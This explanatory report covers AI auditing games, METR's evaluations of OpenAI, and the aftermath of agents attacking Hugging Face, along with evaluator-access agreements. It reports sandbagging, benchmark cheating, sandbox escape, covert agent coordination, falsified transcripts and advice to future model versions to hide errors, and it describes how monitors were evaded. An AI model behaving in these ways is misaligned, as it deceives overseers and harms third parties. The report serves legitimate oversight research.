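*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk had relied on these audits as evidence that its models were not trying to undermine the company. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, such as by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. Petri, Anthropic's automated testing agent, then produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions.

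Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models with Petri's help, and he got all five right. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Someone tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

On its own, the software identified only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but the warnings disappeared from the overall summaries and average scores, probably because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. Bowman found the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Similarly, when Anthropic had trouble with its cybersecurity tests, the evidence was on file but someone had to read it.

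Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, which made the game easier. In one transcript, a model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic, followed by "Is this real or a test?" It reasoned that if this was a test, good behaviour might win it more freedom to do damage later. A model that acted on the same thought without writing it down would have been much harder to catch.

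Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' task far harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The UK AI Security Institute led the exercise, which tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, but a password restored their full performance, which proved that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives, that the red team had added to confuse the auditors.

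A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three honest ones and missing one of the two sandbaggers. A regulator who followed its verdicts would have held back three sound models and approved an unsound one. The team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It also used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the planted oddities also triggered them, and the team had trouble knowing when to trust them.

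In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability, and this exposed the one the team had missed. But it sometimes raised an honest model's score too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team finished with two right out of five, still worse than chance.

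To check a claim about a model's dangerous capabilities, a developer or government needs the model's real score, but doesn't strictly need to know whether it was sandbagging. This kind of training recovered the real score from both sandbagging models, so Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers. They also warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms for its own reasons. The red team trained these models directly to underperform, which may make the underperformance harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident.

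The two games differ too much to give a general rate of false alarms. Bowman had to spot three saboteurs that didn't try to hide, while the British blue team faced opponents who designed their models to defeat it. The British game also had only one blue team. The wider evidence comes from a small group of researchers, too. Samuel Marks co-wrote all six of these studies, and three of them used models built from Llama 3.3 70B. This doesn't suggest that the results are wrong, but auditors with other habits and models with other weaknesses might produce quite different ones.

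### How much access an auditor needs

Before any of these games, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor needs more than a model's outputs. Part of their case is that faults, like dangerous abilities, are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. An auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs matter, and a fault with an unusual trigger may never appear. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the fault.

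The paper therefore calls for white-box access, including permission to fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Auditors can then calculate which changes to an input make the model more likely to fail, or check whether fine-tuning brings back a suppressed ability. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only the model's outputs has to collect answers and look for a slant. But if nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander.

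The later games support some of this. Fine-tuning was the most effective way to detect sandbagging, and Anthropic found that its investigator agent needed both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data to win the hidden-objective game. Reading a model's internals helped less consistently. Probes worked better than transcripts against the sandbaggers, but in AuditBench, tools that read internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group of models, lowered it slightly in the groups trained harder not to confess, and never matched the best black-box tool.

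AuditBench gave its agent no training data to search and no chance to fine-tune the models, so its results count against only one part of the argument. Its best black-box tools also had the model continue plain text or write the user's next message, which an auditor with an ordinary chat account may be unable to do. A developer could allow both without handing over its weights or records, although they might also help people get round the model's refusals. This seems like one of the easiest improvements in access for a developer to offer.

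*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box tests. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and works on any type of system. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That was already a strong claim in 2024, and it is hard to defend now that models can often tell a test from real use.

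Developers have serious reasons to keep auditors at a distance. A competitor could copy a model from stolen weights, a criminal could run it without safeguards, and training records contain trade secrets. Casper and colleagues accept these concerns but think developers can manage them. Auditors could run their analyses remotely, through software that never lets them copy the weights. Designing such software is still an open problem, because an auditor might be able to reconstruct part of the model from some results. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as over 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, a step in this direction. Contracts and professional rules already restrain financial auditors who handle secrets. Casper and colleagues add that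 a developer's own staff may be a greater risk for leaks of know-how, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

Another, less respectable reason to restrict auditors' access is that they are then likely to find less. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. None of the auditing games tested the value of source code, so Google could still be right about that. But the games give reason to doubt that inputs and outputs will be enough to find a fault that a model conceals. Three of the Casper paper's authors also had an interest in the question, because they came from Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from wider access.

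Everyone in this dispute could accept the paper's more modest conclusion that an audit result means little unless readers know what access the auditor had. If Anthropic had hired only the API team, that team could have truthfully reported that it found no hidden objective.

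## An outside evaluator at work: METR and OpenAI in the summer of 2026

METR tests real models, so it usually doesn't learn the right answer, unlike the players of an auditing game. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and says it took its current name and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. It mostly measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks without help, including dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks.

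Between May and August 2026, METR published three studies that relied on confidential access to OpenAI. Each study had different access and different rules on publication, and METR could establish more in some than in others.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Outside testing usually happens shortly before a model's release, but by then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, therefore assessed companies instead of releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also told METR in confidence what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential details could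 be published, and then wrote the public report.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected them to get considerably better at this within months.

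METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents had escaped from sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers run them), given themselves extra permissions, fabricated results and tried to cover their tracks. METR drew on its own tests, the companies' disclosures, system cards and other published work, and an exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. The count therefore probably depends on how hard each company had looked and how much it was willing to share, and a company with weak monitoring could easily have contributed fewer incidents than a careful one. Calculating a rate of misbehaviour would also require knowing how many runs the 44 incidents came from.

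The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the detail highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project without any announcement until it had approved the use of its information. METR accepts that its need for good relations with developers influenced these terms. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

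Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing. Letting companies withdraw unannounced is a more serious problem, because readers can't tell whether a company with worse results took part and left. One reader commented below METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

### One model, three time horizons

On 26 June METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had API access to the finished model and to a version without guardrails, and could read the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). It set out to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

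Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ hours, and $b$ determines how steeply that chance falls. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance is one half. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean the model can keep running for 11 hours. It might finish a task that takes a person 11 hours in a few minutes.

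METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

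METR normally counts every cheating run as a failure, which puts Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. That is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. This rule can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the cheating runs as successes raises the horizon to more than 270 hours, but much of that figure reflects skill at beating the test.

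Excluding the cheating runs gives an estimate of about 71 hours, but it leaves METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is about five and a half years of full-time work.

The higher estimates are also fragile because they lie far beyond the length of the tasks in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b$ is 0.5 and a model completes 80% of ten-hour tasks. The formula then gives a horizon of 160 hours, but if the model completes 85% of them, the horizon is 321 hours. Scoring a handful of ambiguous runs differently would be enough to double the result.

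All three estimates also depend on METR catching the cheating, because any cheating it missed counts as an honest success under every rule. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It therefore does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement on OpenAI's scale. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The judgement was reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the outside check relied partly on evidence from the developer.

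METR also found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment and was willing to report them, the company would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI for its extensive monitoring of internal use. It warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

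OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

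### The attack on Hugging Face

The reassurance about monitoring soon looked too generous. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the day METR published its evaluation, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI server that they were supposed to use only for installing software. OpenAI monitored model reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations where the July attack began.

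The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents that got stuck began leaving one another messages on the internal server. By 8 July they had a busy message board and a route to the internet. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that people had accidentally left in public. From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

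Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity in the company's network on 19 July. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

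On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. As The Decoder describes it, AI companies would log every incident in which an agent seriously misbehaved, and independent researchers would lead or closely review an investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the root cause, such as a training run that had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would fix it.

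Investigators would need access to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, someone would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

OpenAI agreed to a narrower scope the next day. It covered seven questions, mostly about which models had taken part, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. It excluded training, OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation.

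### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned a two-day visit to OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice. By 16 August they had spent six days there and spoken in some depth with nine researchers.

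The extra days changed the results. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader set, but offered to continue without it if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would take much longer.

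To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages related to Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity, and provided a much fuller set. The investigators then had about 1,300 transcripts in total, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 99 to agents in the set. If agents in the set had written only 95% of all messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been about 4%.

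A developer that selects records in good faith can still leave out most of what happened. Here a fairly simple test revealed the omission, and any outside auditor could use the same method.

The fuller records showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

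METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could fool the scorer. This corrects early press reports, including The Decoder's, that they were stealing the answers. The agents on the board had worked out within hours how to produce the code that counted as proof of success. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the code in a forbidden way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the code.

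After they had an answer, the agents kept working for days to deceive a checker that OpenAI wasn't using.

The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so that a transcript might show one command when the agent had run another. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit. They found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, and the agents rarely seemed to be thinking about hiding from people. Still, a good enough forgery might leave no trace in a transcript. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, the agents had also gained control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages before the copy was made, but they can't rule it out.

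### AI agents as readers

Three people could not read this much material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The copies searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but had little time to read some of the rest.

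METR openly says that using AI readers sometimes went badly. One AI reader missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent sent Hugging Face malicious code under a harmless-looking label, Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the episode, suggested that the account might have been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the action.

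Sol had also been one of the attackers. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. They also worried that reading the transcripts might lead it to side with the agents in them.

Some of the findings depend less than others on the reader's reliability. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly secure because it matches a simple text search for transcripts that mentioned the board. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on Sol's judgement. Estimates of the share of agents that showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts ranged from about 20% under a strict definition to about 50% under looser ones. The weakest findings are about what the agents did not do. The conclusion that they seldom tried to deceive people is based on searches that found few examples, but the searcher was inclined to be charitable, and an earlier search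 for deception had missed the falsified entries altogether.

The investigators say they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could examine by hand. But without AI readers, the work would have taken them far longer.

### The two reports of 26 August

The investigators submitted several drafts, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from them. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text says so. METR revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, whereas in June it had changed neither conclusions nor tone.

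METR stands by its findings, but it was aware that a hostile investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted OpenAI to offer the kind of access and editorial independence given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should otherwise require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. METR's worry makes sense only while companies are free to refuse, so it is partly an argument for such a legal requirement.

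Some of the most damaging facts came from a technical report that OpenAI published on the same day. The investigators hadn't seen it in advance, and their job didn't include checking its claims. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its importance. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but METR's agreement gave it no way to find out whether OpenAI had left anything out.

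OpenAI also has an explanation for the agents' behaviour. In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common and that training had reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI believes this began when models trained to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. This is plausible, but it's the kind of claim that METR had proposed outsiders should test. The investigators could neither study the training data nor run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. OpenAI had an obvious safety reason for doing this, but it meant that nobody outside the company could try to reproduce the behaviour.

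OpenAI's most reassuring claim is that its current monitoring of model reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it tested those monitors on an attack it already understood, and during its investigation it had used hindsight to make them better at catching this kind of behaviour. The monitors could do much worse on the next incident. OpenAI later let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring system, and METR reported in October that they had found new vulnerabilities.

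## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Employees of METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company in a trial that ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to the broadcaster CNA, each organisation sent one researcher, and the two could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

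They found several new ways OpenAI's agents could have got around its monitoring and security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the trial ended.

Evaluators have good reason not to publish a detailed list of security holes. But METR and Redwood had also given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every hole that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They had also tested the monitoring on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the summary described a system that was three months out of date. The trial probably made OpenAI more secure, but it did little to help outsiders judge its security.

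### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this part of his plan, which it could carry out alone. The rest needed agreements between companies and between governments.

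Under Amodei's terms, the evaluators would get a desk, a badge, company computers, direct access to staff, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where a regulator's supervisors work alongside a bank's own employees.

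Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is one page long, and independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Reuters points out that it contains nothing on how the evaluations should work, so a company could claim to comply by hosting a resident team of evaluators or by allowing them a brief visit.

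Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter in September. They wanted independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### The dispute over publication

In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, just over three weeks after Amodei had promised to do without it. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

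The companies were worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. One of the sources said the companies had discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction would be reasonable for an individual, but if it covered whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it has since agreed to do. Few other groups could take its place.

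Redactions are hard to negotiate because a trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. If an evaluator finds that a model learned to cheat because of a flaw in how its developer rewards it, readers need to know about the reward method to judge the finding, but those details might also be useful to competitors.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

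That was not the practice in the July trial, or in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its entire post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's position in October was better for evaluators than either arrangement, but it was new, and calling it "standard" overstated how established it was.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed that OpenAI's real reason was his repeated warnings that the company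 was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The three said in their joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

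OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said it had also found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but didn't specify what it was. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company as saying it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI also said the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside organisation.

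Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may have discovered a serious leak that it could not describe without making the damage worse, or it may have wanted to get rid of three persistent critics.

Either way, embedded evaluators have a problem, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong doesn't know what is safe to tell METR, and the cautious choice is to say less. Wang put this more strongly, writing that staff who work closely with outside groups could be next.

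The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It announced those contracts in November, including one with METR.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had moved faster, naming Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator in September, though the two companies had yet to settle what Faculty could see and how it would report. On 15 October Anthropic announced a much fuller arrangement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers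 employee-level access* adds that Anthropic was encouraging its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted. These terms are close to what Amodei promised.

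Accounts of the agreement differ on how it treats customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Reuters reports that METR can't see any of these, while UA.News says Anthropic may remove them from a report. The difference matters most for the architecture, because an evaluator who has seen a design detail can take it into account even if it isn't published.

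METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

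Testing a new evaluator on a small job before trusting it with secrets makes sense, but it gives an evaluator that hopes for promotion a reason to avoid a harsh first report, because the company under review decides which evaluators to promote. Even acting in good faith, Anthropic could end up promoting the evaluators that had criticised it least.

METR may also have too few people. In comments collected by the trade magazine Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He said Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its own case, because large banks get whole teams. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. This is an outsider's guess, but it is plausible because the three Hugging Face investigators had to give most of their reading to AI agents for a single incident.

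### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the resources each assessor receives depend on its task.

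METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It can sample checkpoints and read records of the model's work and the monitors' flags. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the alignment assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.

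Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but outsiders shouldn't expect Goodfire to judge whether any safety claim is true.

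The nonprofit Transluce will study OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the aim as finding out how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. This is a good choice of subject because OpenAI relied largely on internal tests that outsiders couldn't examine when it shelved one model and released its successor.

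Apollo will send six researchers to OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes much of what the researchers will be able to see.

The table compares the terms for Apollo and Transluce with those for METR at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
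|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can see | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many old transcripts, safety documents |
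| Interviews | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
| Who sets the questions | METR controls its methods and criteria | Apollo works on the four claims, for agreed models and periods | Transluce works on OpenAI's alignment tests and can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse |
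| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | It may publicly dispute a redaction | It may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It may report refused requests, and any restriction that meaningfully affected its conclusions |

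Even the OpenAI agreements are a big improvement on the summer's arrangements. If all six Apollo researchers work full time, they will put in 24 person-months, compared with about six person-weeks in the July trial. On Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance levels, Apollo's access looks roughly like AAL-2, which includes interviews and samples of training records. METR's access at Anthropic is broader but still falls short of AAL-3, where an auditor can examine anything.

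Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the most restrictive of its terms bars it from publishing results about that model. If the model had the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, Transluce could not mention them in the public report.

However, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a body with authority over OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides the devices and workspace.

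### Apollo's four claims

Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. It will test four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. For the first, it can read reinforcement learning records, including the models' reasoning and rewards, and query checkpoints. It could, for example, look for cases where a model deceived its monitors and was rewarded for the result. According to UA.News, OpenAI has already found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users.

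Even if Apollo confirms the second and third claims from its records, it has little reason for confidence if the fourth is false. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its written reasoning, Apollo could find no attempts in tests or internal use either because there were none or because the model hid them well.

One clear case of a model attempting subversion at work would be enough to reject the third claim, but Apollo can search only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. A favourable report would provide little evidence about a model OpenAI trained the following month.

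OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may not always be able to tell why a record is missing. Like the Hugging Face investigators, Apollo would be wise to test its records for gaps from the start.

The strangest clause bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and report it if it found one. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

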